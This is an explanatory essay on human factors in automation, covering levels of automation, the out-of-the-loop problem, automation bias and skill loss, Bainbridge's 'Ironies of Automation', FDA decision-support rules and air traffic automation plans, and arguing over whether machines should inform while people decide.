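# Automated decision-making, the human operator, and the case for automating information rather than decisions

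## What an operator does and which parts a machine can take over

Automation means having a device or system do all or part of something that a person used to do. It seldom removes the person altogether. An airliner on autopilot still has pilots, a power plant with automatic controls still has a control-room crew, and a hospital with diagnostic software still has doctors who are responsible for the patient. Researchers call such a person the operator. The operator is responsible for a process, works with the automation or supervises it, and is expected to step in when it fails.

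The designer of such a system must decide which parts of the work to automate. This decision matters most when the machine fails, because people may lose the ability to take over work they no longer do. One well-known answer is that machines should gather and present information while people decide what to do, at least until machines decide reliably enough. This answer is imprecise because both handling information and making decisions can be automated to different degrees.

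### Four functions

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits an operator's task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A machine can do each of these to any extent, from not at all to entirely. Engineers had long assumed that either the person or the machine did the whole task.

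Suppose a patient's blood pressure starts to fall after an operation. A monitor acquires information by measuring the pressure, and it sounds an alarm. Software analyzes the reading together with the patient's temperature and laboratory results, and identifies sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, as the likely cause. The software then helps choose an action by recommending a drug that narrows the blood vessels, and a dose. Finally, a pump carries out the action by infusing the drug.

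The hospital does not have to automate these functions in order. A doctor can accept a computer's diagnosis and choose the treatment alone, or make the diagnosis alone and let software pick the treatment. A machine's appearance doesn't reveal which function it performs. An ordinary infusion pump delivers the dose that a nurse has set. But *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), a guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), includes examples of systems that change the infusion rate by themselves as the measured blood pressure changes. These systems choose the dose as well as deliver it. The FDA expects them to spare caregivers much routine readjustment, but warns that less involvement by clinicians can also create hazards.

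Information support means automating only the first two functions in the scheme. The machine finds, filters, combines and displays information, but does not propose or choose an action. Decision automation means automating the choice, and ranges from a machine that recommends one action to a machine that chooses without the operator. The non-decision functions are all the functions except the choice, including carrying the action out.

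Automating information alone can strongly affect an operator's work. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists six things a machine might do with raw data: filter it, send it to the people who need it, transform it, attach a degree of confidence to it, check one sensor against another, and answer requests for it. Filtering can mean greying out the less relevant aircraft on a controller's screen or removing them. The controller can still check a greyed-out aircraft, but will have trouble correcting for one that isn't shown. Transformation can mean computing how soon two aircraft would meet and turning that time into a priority score. Showing the controller that score is close to recommending which pair to deal with first, so the border between analysing and choosing is partly a matter of judgement.

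### How much of a decision

The level of automation is how much of one function the machine does. For the choice of action, it is usually measured on a ten-level scale that goes back to work by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978. In the National Research Council version, the computer gives no help at level 1. At level 2 it offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it "suggests one alternative". At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes in time. From level 7 up it acts before telling the person, and the levels differ in how much the person learns afterwards, up to level 10, where the computer ignores the person.

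Most of the argument is about levels 2 to 4. At all three, nothing happens until the person makes the final choice, but the mental work is quite different. At level 2, the doctor sees every treatment for the falling blood pressure and has to compare them. At level 3, the software has already discarded some, and a doctor who would have picked one of those may never think of it. At level 4, the doctor has a single proposal to accept or reject. Observers could reasonably describe this as either a human decision with computer advice or a computer decision with a human signature. The definitions above don't resolve this, because information support stops before the machine proposes any action and decision automation begins when it recommends one, which leaves menus and shortlists in between.

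The National Research Council panel noted that, at these levels, an air traffic controller could either speak the recommended instruction over the radio or send it to the aircraft with a single keystroke. Using the keystroke makes level 4 hard to tell from level 5.

American medical regulators have had to draw a line in this area. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's 2022 guidance denied the exemption to software that gave "a single, specific, selected output" instead of a list (quoted in Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). According to the law firm Covington's *What FDA guidance means for the future of health software* (2026), critics objected that developers then had to invent alternatives even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best course.

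The FDA partly relaxed its position in January 2026. In a March presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), its officials explained that a list of options, ranked or not, still counts as support, and that a single specific output still does not. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the agency can still withdraw this leniency.

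The difference between a list and a single answer seems smaller than the rule implies, since a doctor in a hurry may read only the top item of a ranked list. The rule's categories also don't match the four functions. A definite diagnosis counts as a specific output, just as a treatment does, and the FDA also regulates sepsis alarms, partly because the doctor must act on them quickly. In the scheme of Parasuraman and colleagues, diagnoses and alarms are both information. So a regulator and a psychologist who both want machines to "support" decisions can have different machines in mind.

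### Ranking whole systems

A level of automation describes one function, so to compare whole systems, researchers use the degree of automation, which rises when the machine does more of a function or takes on a later one. A monitor that only sounds an alarm has a low degree. The degree rises if the machine also diagnoses the problem, rises again if it recommends a drug, and rises further if it infuses the drug automatically.

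This ranking puts systems in order without measuring the distance between them. The step from diagnosing to recommending could matter far more than the step from alarm to diagnosis, and the ranking would not reflect the difference. Some pairs of systems cannot be ranked at all. Suppose one hospital has software that makes complete diagnoses but never mentions treatment, while another has a crude alarm that comes with a shortlist of drugs. The diagnostic software does more of an early function, the alarm reaches a later one, and there is no common unit for comparing them. Because the ranking gives only an order, a "medium" degree of automation means a middle place among the systems in a particular comparison, and the medium system in one laboratory may be the most automated one in another.

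The National Research Council panel was more cautious still and warned against treating its scales even as an ordering. Jamieson and Skraaning, who work on complex process control, go further and doubt that models of this kind describe what operators do in complex process plants.

### What can go wrong for the operator

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge automation first by its effects on the people who work with it, then by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Parasuraman's *Designing automation for human use* names four such effects: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill.

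Situation awareness is perceiving what is going on, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. The doctor treating the patient above has it when they notice the fall in pressure, recognise a probable infection, and expect harm to the kidneys if nothing changes. When a machine does part of the work, the operator also has to keep track of the machine. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible case of losing track, because the crew may have commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead of one at an angle of 3.3 degrees.

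After a machine has been doing a task, operators are less able to notice that it has failed and to take over. This is called the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Experimenters look for it by measuring both routine performance, which is how well operator and machine do together while the automation works properly, and return-to-manual performance, which is how well operators do the task by hand after the automation stops. A system can do excellently on the first measure and poorly on the second, and experimenters won't detect the difference if they never switch the machine off during a trial.

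Complacency is checking automation less often than its error rate warrants, so a pilot who rarely checks an instrument that almost never errs may be using attention sensibly. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when people had several tasks at once and the manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention.

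Automation bias is following wrong advice from a machine, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The FDA calls these errors of commission and omission, and says urgency makes them more likely because the user has no time to consider anything else. Errors of omission can happen even when the machine makes no recommendations, such as when an alarm fails to sound, so limiting the machine to providing information does not rule out automation bias.

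Skill loss is a lasting decline in what a person can do unaided. People often confuse it with the out-of-the-loop problem, in which an operator loses track of a process after handing it over. That can happen within minutes, and the operator can recover by studying the displays, if there is time. A pilot who has hardly flown by hand for a year may know exactly what the aircraft is doing and still fly it badly, and studying the displays won't restore the skill. The US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes the two problems in its design standard. According to the FAA's *Automation*, users who are less actively involved may be less aware of important information and slower to respond to an emergency, and in the long term may lose knowledge or skills. The two problems also need different evidence, because an experiment that lasts an afternoon can show a loss of awareness but cannot show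 that a skill has faded over months.

### Three proposals under one slogan

"Let the machine inform and the human decide" can stand for at least three designs.

The strictest approach limits automation to providing information. At the bedside, the monitor raises the alarm and the software displays the probable diagnosis. The doctor then chooses the drug and the dose, and the staff give it themselves.

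A looser design automates everything except the decision. The doctor still chooses the drug and the dose with no recommendation from the software, but a pump delivers them. Some evidence suggests that the difference from the information-only design is more than convenience. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment in which thirty people controlled a simulated process under various divisions of labour, with occasional failures of the automation. While the automation worked, performance improved most when the machine carried out the actions. After a failure, people recovered worse if the machine had been carrying out the actions for them. If this result holds beyond the simulation, keeping the decision is not enough by itself to keep an operator ready, and evidence for information support does not necessarily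 support automating the action as well.

The most permissive design lets the machine recommend but not choose. The software proposes the drug, and the doctor accepts or refuses. In the terms used above, this is decision automation, at level 4 of the scale, although its defenders can truthfully say that a human makes every decision. They can also point to cases like the antibiotic, where a good recommendation may save time and prevent a mistake. Someone who favours information support only will answer that the doctor is now checking the machine's answer instead of working out what to do, and that a person who mostly checks may be less able to manage when the recommendations stop or go wrong. Experiments can test this disagreement by comparing how people behave when they have a single recommendation with how they behave when they have the same information and no recommendation.

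## Why people who no longer decide are poorly placed to take over

Much of the theory behind the out-of-the-loop problem goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper on industrial process control. Bainbridge described a designer who considers operators unreliable and so automates as much as possible, but still leaves them every task that nobody could work out how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to how a person will manage them. Usually the operator has to check that the automatic system is working and, when it isn't, take over or call someone more experienced. Bainbridge argued that both jobs are harder for someone who has stopped running the process.

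### Watching for something that almost never happens

Vigilance experiments had found by 1950 that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that an alarm has to detect unlikely faults, but someone then has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the attention problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

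The half-hour limit applies to any machine that monitors something on a person's behalf, so we should expect problems with information support as well as decision automation. They should be milder when people need the readings for their own decisions. Bainbridge pointed out that people who control a plant by hand notice odd behaviour in the variables they use for control, but may be no better than anyone else at noticing changes in other variables. Similarly, a doctor who chooses the treatment has a reason to look at the patient's blood pressure, but no particular reason to wonder what the software has left off the screen.

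When a computer makes decisions by weighing more factors than a person can, and does so faster, no one can check it as it works. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the computer is there because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge proposed making the computer decide by methods, and at a pace, that the operator can follow, even if this is technically less efficient.

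### The picture in the operator's head

An operator who notices a fault must know what state the process is in before taking over. In Bainbridge's view, operators who run a plant by hand keep in their heads the results of predictions and decisions they have already made, such as "that tank will be full in ten minutes, so I'll open the valve after I've dealt with the pump," rather than raw readings. This picture takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

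Someone who has been supervising an automatic plant has made few of the decisions that taking over requires. If a fault needs a quick response, they must act on very little information because there is no time to check and think.

The strongest theoretical reason for leaving the choice of action with people is that operators come to understand the situation by deciding what to do. Operators with information support still have to decide, but those whose machine decides may have the same screen in view for the whole shift without building that understanding. A single recommendation falls somewhere in between, depending on whether the operator works through the problem before accepting it.

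Keeping people in practice as decision-makers helps only in emergencies that leave them some time to think. When a fault develops within seconds and without warning, even an operator who knows exactly what the plant is doing cannot react in time, and Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response would work. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

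### From producing an answer to reading one

Endsley and Kiris, in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), wrote that automation lowers operators' situation awareness by making them less vigilant and more complacent, by shifting them from active to passive processing of information, and by changing the feedback they receive. After an experiment with an automated navigation task, they judged the shift to passive processing to be the most likely cause of the loss of situation awareness they had measured.

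Passive processing is a vague idea, and researchers often support it with a finding about memory called the generation effect. People remember things better when they have produced them themselves. Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, gave 24 students a hundred cards each. Half the students read complete word pairs, such as "rapid" and "fast". The other half saw "rapid" and the letter "f", and had to come up with a synonym starting with that letter. Everyone said both words aloud. Afterwards, they had to pick out the second word of each pair when it was shown with two new words. The students who had produced the words recognised more of them and were more confident in their answers.

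By analogy, a doctor who works out which drug to give should remember more about the case than one who reads "give this drug" on a screen. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, expressed this idea as "if you don't act, you can't remember". The idea predicts that decision automation will harm the operator's understanding. A recommendation should also do some of the same harm, because reading one resembles reading the completed word pair.

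But the analogy is fairly loose. In one of their experiments Slamecka and Graf also tested memory for the first word of each pair, which students had used as a cue to produce the second. Producing the second word did not improve recognition of the first, even though students had to attend to the first word to find a rhyme for it. A later test, in which students had to recall the words, did not settle the question. In the hospital the drug corresponds to the produced word, and the pressure, temperature and laboratory results correspond to the cues. A doctor taking over from a failed machine needs to know the readings more than the name of the last drug. So the generation effect alone doesn't guarantee that choosing keeps a person aware of the situation. Bainbridge's account supports the argument better, because in it operators build their picture of the process from their earlier decisions.

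The effect is also an argument against automating information. If producing an answer fixes it in memory, then a doctor who reads "probable sepsis" on a screen should come away with less understanding than one who makes the diagnosis, even though the doctor still picks the treatment. Bainbridge had a similar worry about displays. Memory research at the time suggested that people remember material better the more they process its meaning, so an operator might learn little about how a plant works from a display so well designed that it takes no thought to read. Bainbridge offered this as speculation, and added that such displays always support fast reactions. They may be less good at teaching what an operator needs when something unfamiliar happens.

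### Feedback that the machine removes or rearranges

People who act on a process directly often find out within seconds whether they have made a mistake. When they set up an automatic system instead, they get less of this feedback and can make the same kinds of mistake without noticing.

Automatic control can also hide a fault in the process itself. The controller compensates for each small deviation, so the readings stay normal until it can no longer compensate. A pump that raises the dose of a drug whenever a patient's blood pressure drops could keep the pressure steady for some time while the patient got worse. The rising dose would be evidence of the decline, but a nurse watching only the pressure would miss it. Bainbridge proposed that automatic systems should monitor for unusual movements as well as correct them, and should fail obviously.

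This hazard comes from machines that adjust the process by themselves. A machine that only provides information cannot cause it, because it doesn't change the process. A doctor who sets each new dose personally would know that the patient kept needing more.

Information support changes feedback differently, by changing what people see. A display that suits normal operation can hide the start of something abnormal. Endsley, in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, described this problem in the flight management system, the computer into which pilots enter their route. Its map clearly showed the planned route but did not show terrain vertically. If a pilot entered the wrong route, the map showed it just as clearly. The pilot could check the map against a paper chart, but that took time, and the two did not always use the same names for the same points. Operators can also come to depend on computer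 displays that are unavailable in an emergency, so Bainbridge relayed a suggestion to wire the most important instruments directly.

### Where attention goes

Researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately, the first in people monitoring automatic systems and the second in people using decision aids. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review argued that both depend on where people direct their attention. Suppose a doctor has stopped comparing the software's output with the patient's readings. If the software misses a problem, the doctor misses it too, which is an error of omission. If the software recommends the wrong drug, the doctor prescribes it without having seen the reading that contradicts the recommendation, which is an error of commission.

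Some people look at the reading that contradicts the machine and still follow the machine, so the problem can't be only where they look. They may see the number without thinking about what it means. Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

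Wickens uses a model of scanning that shows why attention drifts away from a good machine. It estimates how likely a person is to look at a given display from four quantities:

likelihood of looking = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how much a display stands out, and effort is how much work it takes to move the eyes to it. Expectancy is how often something happens on the display, and value is the importance of the task it serves. A display that would reveal a machine's mistakes has high value. But if the machine is almost never wrong, little happens on that display, so expectancy is low and the person looks elsewhere.

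The model does not distinguish between a machine that informs and one that decides. A reliable diagnosis draws attention away from the raw readings just as a reliable recommendation does. But a diagnosis leaves the doctor with more thinking to do before the machine's error reaches the patient. A doctor given a wrong recommendation only has to agree to it, while one given a wrong diagnosis must still choose a treatment and may notice while choosing that the diagnosis doesn't fit.

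### Better machines, worse supervisors

If people watch reliable machines less closely, improving a machine makes its remaining failures harder to handle. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls this the automation conundrum, in which operators become less aware of the situation and less able to take over as designers make a system more autonomous and reliable. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's announcement of the article, quotes Endsley as expecting the conundrum to undermine safety in many applications for as long as the systems need human oversight.

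Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, restate the conundrum for newer systems. They argue that a supervisor needs enough knowledge to understand what the system is doing and the power to intervene, so a stop button alone is not enough for oversight. They also cite a review of automated driving in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before taking over. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels 750 metres in that time.

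Endsley's definition of the conundrum combines greater reliability and greater autonomy, which designers can change separately. Greater reliability should lead operators to check the machine less, whether it informs or decides, so the conundrum applies even to a near-perfect sepsis alarm that only informs. Greater autonomy takes decisions away from operators and, if Bainbridge was right, they also lose their up-to-date picture of what the system is doing. Limiting a machine to providing information avoids the losses that come with autonomy, but not the reduced checking that comes with reliability.

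A more reliable machine can still be safer overall, despite the conundrum. Suppose a system fails ten times a year and its operators catch nine of the failures, so that one does harm. An improved version fails once a year, and the operators, who now pay less attention, catch that failure half the time. Harm then occurs once every two years on average, instead of every year. Even if the operators never caught the failure, there would be one harmful failure a year, the same as before. The improved version could still do more harm if the remaining failures are the most serious ones, or if the operators' inattention also affects other parts of their work.

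### The first supervisors and the ones after them

All of this can happen to a highly skilled person within one shift, but Bainbridge also described a slower loss of skill. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects until the process swings around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when they take over. They also can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy control. And because people take over when something has already gone wrong, the job requires more skill than usual.

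People can also retrieve their knowledge of the process easily only if they use it often, and they acquire it by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace that experience. The supervisors of automated plants in the early 1980s had once run such plants by hand, and the systems were, in Bainbridge's phrase, "riding on their skills". Later generations would not have those skills. If this is right, a plant could perform well for years and then handle emergencies worse as its veterans retired, even if the machinery stayed the same. A trial in the early years would not reveal the problem.

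Each design is likely to erode the skill it replaces. A doctor gets less practice at diagnosis when software diagnoses, and less practice at choosing when it recommends. Bainbridge wrote that an operator who follows a computer's advice reacts more slowly and gets no practice in being "intelligent". Automating the action takes away manual practice, even when the person makes every decision. Information support therefore protects the skill of choosing, but the doctor may still be unable to work out what is wrong when the display fails. Bainbridge's remedy was regular practice, either by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift or by using a simulator. The most successful systems hardly ever need a person, so they may need the most spending on training.

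### Competing effects of unknown size

Automation has mixed effects, because it also frees people to think. Bainbridge cites a study in which pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal conditions outside the aircraft. They reported planning more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because they no longer had to fly at the same time. In another study, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. We can't predict from theory whether the freed attention or the lost involvement will matter more in a particular job.

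It is also unclear how much understanding people lose because they no longer produce the answers, and how much because machines don't show what they are doing. Wickens treats these as rival explanations with different remedies. If people lose track because they no longer act, designers have to give decisions back to them and accept worse routine performance. But if the problem is that people can't see the machine's data and reasons, a better display could restore their awareness while the machine keeps deciding, which would remove much of the case for limiting machines to providing information.

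In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people doing a simulated control task had higher situation awareness when the machine selected among the options. The theory suggests the opposite, because making the selection themselves should have kept people involved.

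## The argument for automating information but leaving decisions to people

Endsley and Kaber's result is awkward for anyone who wants people to keep the decisions, but the case for doing so does not depend on awareness alone. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine that chooses actions will sometimes choose wrongly or stop working.
2. The operator then has to recover.
3. Operators recover better if they have been making the decisions themselves.
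4. A machine that only provides information gives much of the benefit of automation and does less damage to recovery.
5. Designers should therefore automate information and leave decisions to people, at least until machines decide more reliably.

People who reject the conclusion usually reject a particular step. An engineer who plans a plant with no operator rejects step 2. A doctor who thinks the software is better than any colleague may accept steps 1 to 4 but still think the limit would cause more mistakes than it prevents.

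### Failure and recovery

The 1998 National Research Council panel gave several reasons to expect failures even from well-tested automation. Engineers who test hardware at two nearby settings can usually assume it works in between, but they can't assume this about software, because a tiny change in the input can produce completely different behaviour and there are too many possible inputs to try. One of the panel's examples was the crash of an Airbus A330 at Toulouse in 1994. As the autopilot began to level the aircraft off, it fixed a schedule of climb rates that suited the conditions at that moment. The flight included a simulated engine failure, but the software carried on as though both engines were giving full power. The aircraft pitched up steeply, lost speed and crashed.

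Other failures start outside the machine. A construction worker with a backhoe once cut the power to New York's approach control centre, and the panel doubted that any analyst would have thought to include this in a reliability estimate.

The panel assumed step 2, that the operator must recover, and did not try to prove it. In the National Research Council summary, the study's central premise is that controllers must be able to intervene when software fails, or even take over by hand. Parasuraman and colleagues later made this conditional. Even full automation of a risky decision may be reasonable if the designers never expect an operator to take over. Otherwise, the designers have to show that the operator will not lose awareness, become complacent or lose skill.

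Designers can also build systems that can recover from failure without relying on skills that are likely to fade, as the National Research Council panel recommended. For example, an air traffic system might have a simple backup computer that keeps aircraft apart until the main one is working again. The more designers can do this, the less reason there is to leave decisions with people just to keep them in practice.

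To work out how a failure would affect safety, the panel compared the time controllers need to recover with the time they have before aircraft come too close. The first should grow as controllers lose awareness and skill, and the second shrinks if automation lets more aircraft into the same airspace. Suppose controllers need 40 seconds to sort out the traffic after a failure and have 90. If automation raises the time they need to 60 seconds and cuts the time they have to 50, a failure that used to be manageable becomes dangerous. The panel called its recovery-time curve plausible but hypothetical, and it noted that automation can also raise capacity by spreading traffic out.

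This part of the argument also applies to information support. A display that helps controllers handle more aircraft shortens the time they have to respond after a failure just as much as software that issues instructions does.

### What deciding preserves and what information provides

The panel thought controllers need to see what the machine is doing and also make active choices. It relied partly on Slamecka and Graf's experiment, so the doubts about that analogy apply here too.

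The panel illustrated the benefits of automating information with software that predicts where aircraft will conflict. Controllers who rely on it may slowly lose the ability to project flight paths in their heads. But they see conflicts coming more clearly and may solve them better, so the net effect on their work could be positive.

Christopher Wickens, who chaired the panel, put the contrast more strongly in *Panel Recommends Types Of Automation For Air-Traffic Control* (1998), a press release from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. He said that automation that integrates and displays information increases a controller's situation awareness, while automation that carries out actions may decrease it. Choosing an action lies between the two, and the contrast leaves unclear which effect automating that step would have.

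The panel's own evidence was more mixed than this. Controllers traditionally tracked each flight on a paper strip that they updated by hand. The panel cited research by Isaac that linked automatic updating to a loss of awareness when the radar failed. Updating strips only involves handling information, so step 4 is defensible at most as the claim that automating information does less damage than automating decisions. Pooled experiments suggest that the harm grows when automation moves from information to action, but in other experiments information support also biased people's choices.

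### What the panel recommended

The 1998 panel was less restrictive than later summaries can make it sound. The National Research Council recommended high levels of automation for acquiring, integrating and presenting information, provided the automation was reliable. In the same recommendation, it called for decision aids for controllers, and singled out those for resolving conflicts and keeping aircraft apart as especially important in the near future.

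For choosing actions, the panel recommended high levels of automation where there was relatively little uncertainty and risk, as when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next controller and the consequences are easy to predict. The outcome of an instruction to a pilot is less certain, since the pilot may misunderstand it or be unable to comply. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the panel recommended that automation go no further than suggesting a preferred option, which is level 4 on the ten-level scale.

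The panel endorsed the permissive design, in which the machine recommends and the person chooses. Limiting machines to providing information would be stricter than the panel advised.

The panel also said that designers of more ambitious automation would have to prevent losses of vigilance, awareness, skill and teamwork, and make sure that controllers could recover from a failure. In the chapter of recommendations, these safeguards apply above the level at which a system suggests one option, but in the summary they apply "at or above" that level. The difference may be a drafting error, but it determines whether a system that only suggests one option needs the safeguards.

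The panel also recommended that controllers carry out an action by hand or by voice when the machine narrows the options to a few, and especially when it suggests only one. A controller who has to speak an instruction is more likely to read it than one who presses a key. Similarly, when controllers send instructions to an aircraft digitally, the panel wanted the pilot to choose to load them into the flight computer rather than have them load automatically.

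Parasuraman, Wickens and their colleagues set much the same limit two years later. In one of their examples, an aircraft has to climb through the altitude of other aircraft. Software can offer the controller alternatives, but it should not select one without the controller.

Endsley's advice is stricter than the panel's about automating decisions and looser about automating actions. Endsley wants designers to support the operator's situation awareness instead of supplying decisions, and considers routine actions better candidates for automation than the thinking behind them. For the patient with falling blood pressure, the panel's approach would let the software propose a drug, as long as the doctor then decided and set the pump by hand. Under Endsley's approach, the software would show the evidence of sepsis without naming a drug, and the pump could then deliver whatever the doctor chose.

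### Comparing the machine's mistakes with the person's

None of this advice gives a number for how reliable a machine has to be. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a way to calculate whether a person or a machine should do the job of detecting failures. It requires the rates at which each of them misses real failures and raises false alarms. It also requires the probability of a failure and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, which are the same whoever does the detecting. Written out as an ordinary comparison of expected values, the machine is the better choice when

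p × (person's miss rate − machine's miss rate) × M > (1 − p) × (machine's false-alarm rate − person's false-alarm rate) × F

Here p is the probability of a failure in a given period. M is how much worse it is to miss a failure than to catch it, and F is how much worse a false alarm is than correctly doing nothing.

Suppose the person misses 10% of failures and raises false alarms in 1% of normal periods, while the machine misses only 1% of failures but raises false alarms in 5% of normal periods. If a failure occurs in one period out of a hundred, the machine is better only when a miss is more than 44 times as bad as a false alarm. If failures are ten times rarer, a miss has to be about 444 times as bad, because there are fewer failures for the machine to catch that the person would miss.

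When a hazard is rare, even a sensitive warning system can produce mostly false alarms. The National Research Council panel described a system that detects 99.9% of hazards and gives a false alarm 5.9% of the time when there is no hazard. If the hazard is present one time in a thousand, only about one alarm in 59 is real, and people may begin to ignore the system. Machines that only provide information must therefore be reliable too.

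Sheridan and Parasuraman wrote that their method can also compare different modes of automation. But its inputs are fixed error rates for the person and the machine, treated as alternatives. They don't include the chance that an operator recovers from a machine's bad decision, which is the subject of the argument for keeping decisions with people.

A simple model can add that chance. It is an illustration for this argument, not a published result, and its numbers are invented. Let

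- q be the share of cases that the machine decides wrongly,
- r be the chance that the operator notices and recovers,
- k be the cost of a machine error that nobody recovers from, relative to the cost of a person's error, and
- e be the error rate of a person who decides with information support.

Decision automation then causes an average loss of q(1 − r)k per case, and a person with information support causes an average loss of e. Decision automation wins when q(1 − r)k is less than e. The break-even error rate for the machine is e divided by (1 − r)k. If the person errs in 2% of cases, it comes out as follows:

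| Chance of recovery (r) | Relative cost of a machine error (k) | Break-even error rate (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 2% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.5% |

Suppose operators start out recovering from 60% of the machine's errors, and this falls to 20% as their skill fades. With k at 1, the break-even error rate drops from 5% to 2.5%. A machine that errs in 3% of cases would look like a good purchase in its first year, when it leaves unrecovered errors in 1.2% of cases. Once the operators were out of practice, that rate would rise to 2.4%, which is higher than the error rate of the people it replaced.

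Even in the row with no recovery, the machine only has to match the person's own error rate of 2%. If its errors do no more harm than a person's, the loss of recovery can't by itself justify keeping decisions from a machine that makes fewer mistakes. Within this model, defenders of the limit have to argue either that machines still make more mistakes than well-informed people or that machines' unrecovered mistakes do more harm.

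Machine errors probably do more harm than human errors in some cases. A doctor who misjudges a dose harms one patient, but a faulty software rule can give the wrong dose to every similar patient until somebody notices. An automated system may also fail in crowded conditions that would not exist without it, as the panel feared for air traffic.

The model's answer could change under different assumptions. The model treats the cases as independent and measures only the average loss, so someone who cares most about avoiding a single catastrophe would need a different rule. It assumes that operators never override a correct decision, which makes automated decisions look better than they would be in practice. It also assumes that nobody catches the person's mistakes. If colleagues caught half of them, every break-even value in the table would halve.

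### How long is the short term?

Many people who would leave decisions to humans say they mean only for now. According to the 1998 press release, the panel said the FAA should concentrate on tools for understanding and predicting situations because decision automation in air traffic control was "still too primitive to be reliable." The National Research Council report itself makes a similar but narrower remark, that learning systems were not yet ready for operational use. But where the report limits decision automation, it refers to the uncertainty and risk of the task and doesn't mention how primitive the technology was. Better software would remove the reason given in the press release, but it would not make a pilot's response to an instruction much more predictable.

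"Primitive" no longer describes the best current systems. "Building Medical Superintelligence" (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reported a study in *Science* that compared Microsoft AI's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before settling on an answer. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

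These scores don't show that the system should take over decisions. Diagnosis is analysis of information in the four-function scheme, so a hospital could use the system and still leave every choice of treatment to its doctors. The system did choose which tests to order, however, and that is a choice of action. The comparison was with physicians working without the system, so it doesn't provide e, the error rate in the model above for a doctor who has the machine's information. Nor does it provide r, the chance that a doctor would catch one of the system's 17 wrong answers in every hundred very hard cases. The simulated cases also don't test how well doctors would diagnose during a software failure if they had not made a difficult diagnosis for a year.

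It would therefore be sensible to end the short term when measured results justify it, rather than on a set date. Designers would have to measure how often the machine makes wrong decisions on the actual task, how often operators recover from them, and how much harm follows when they don't. They would also have to measure recovery again after several years, because the operators measured in the first months learned the job by doing it themselves, and later operators may not have.

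One reason to wait is that automating decisions is harder to reverse than leaving them to people. A hospital that keeps decisions with its doctors can still hand them to a machine next year, but if it hands them over now and regrets it, it can't simply go back, because its doctors may have lost some of the skill that made their error rate 2%. While the hospital waits, though, its doctors will make mistakes that the machine would have avoided.

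### Phased plans and existing rules

Europe's air traffic planners intend to move the limit on automation in scheduled stages. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which coordinates the modernisation of European air traffic management, defines five levels of automation in the 2025 edition of its master plan. At level 0, the machine gathers and analyses information and the controller takes every decision, though the machine may help carry it out. At level 1, the machine offers several options. At level 2, it proposes the best one, the controller confirms it or finds another, and the machine carries it out. At level 3, the machine chooses and acts while the controller supervises. At level 4, it acts silently within a predefined scope and requests supervision when it reaches the limits of that scope.

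The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap* forecasts that European air traffic management will operate at level 0 by 2030, at level 2 by 2035, and at level 4 for certain phases of flight by 2045. On that timetable, automation would still be giving controllers information and leaving them the decisions more than thirty years after the American panel reported.

The step planned for 2035 stays within the panel's limit on automating the choice of actions, because the controller still has the final say. But it does not follow the panel's advice on carrying them out. The panel wanted controllers to act by hand when the machine suggests a single option, so that they would review the suggestion. At SESAR's level 2, the machine acts once the controller has approved.

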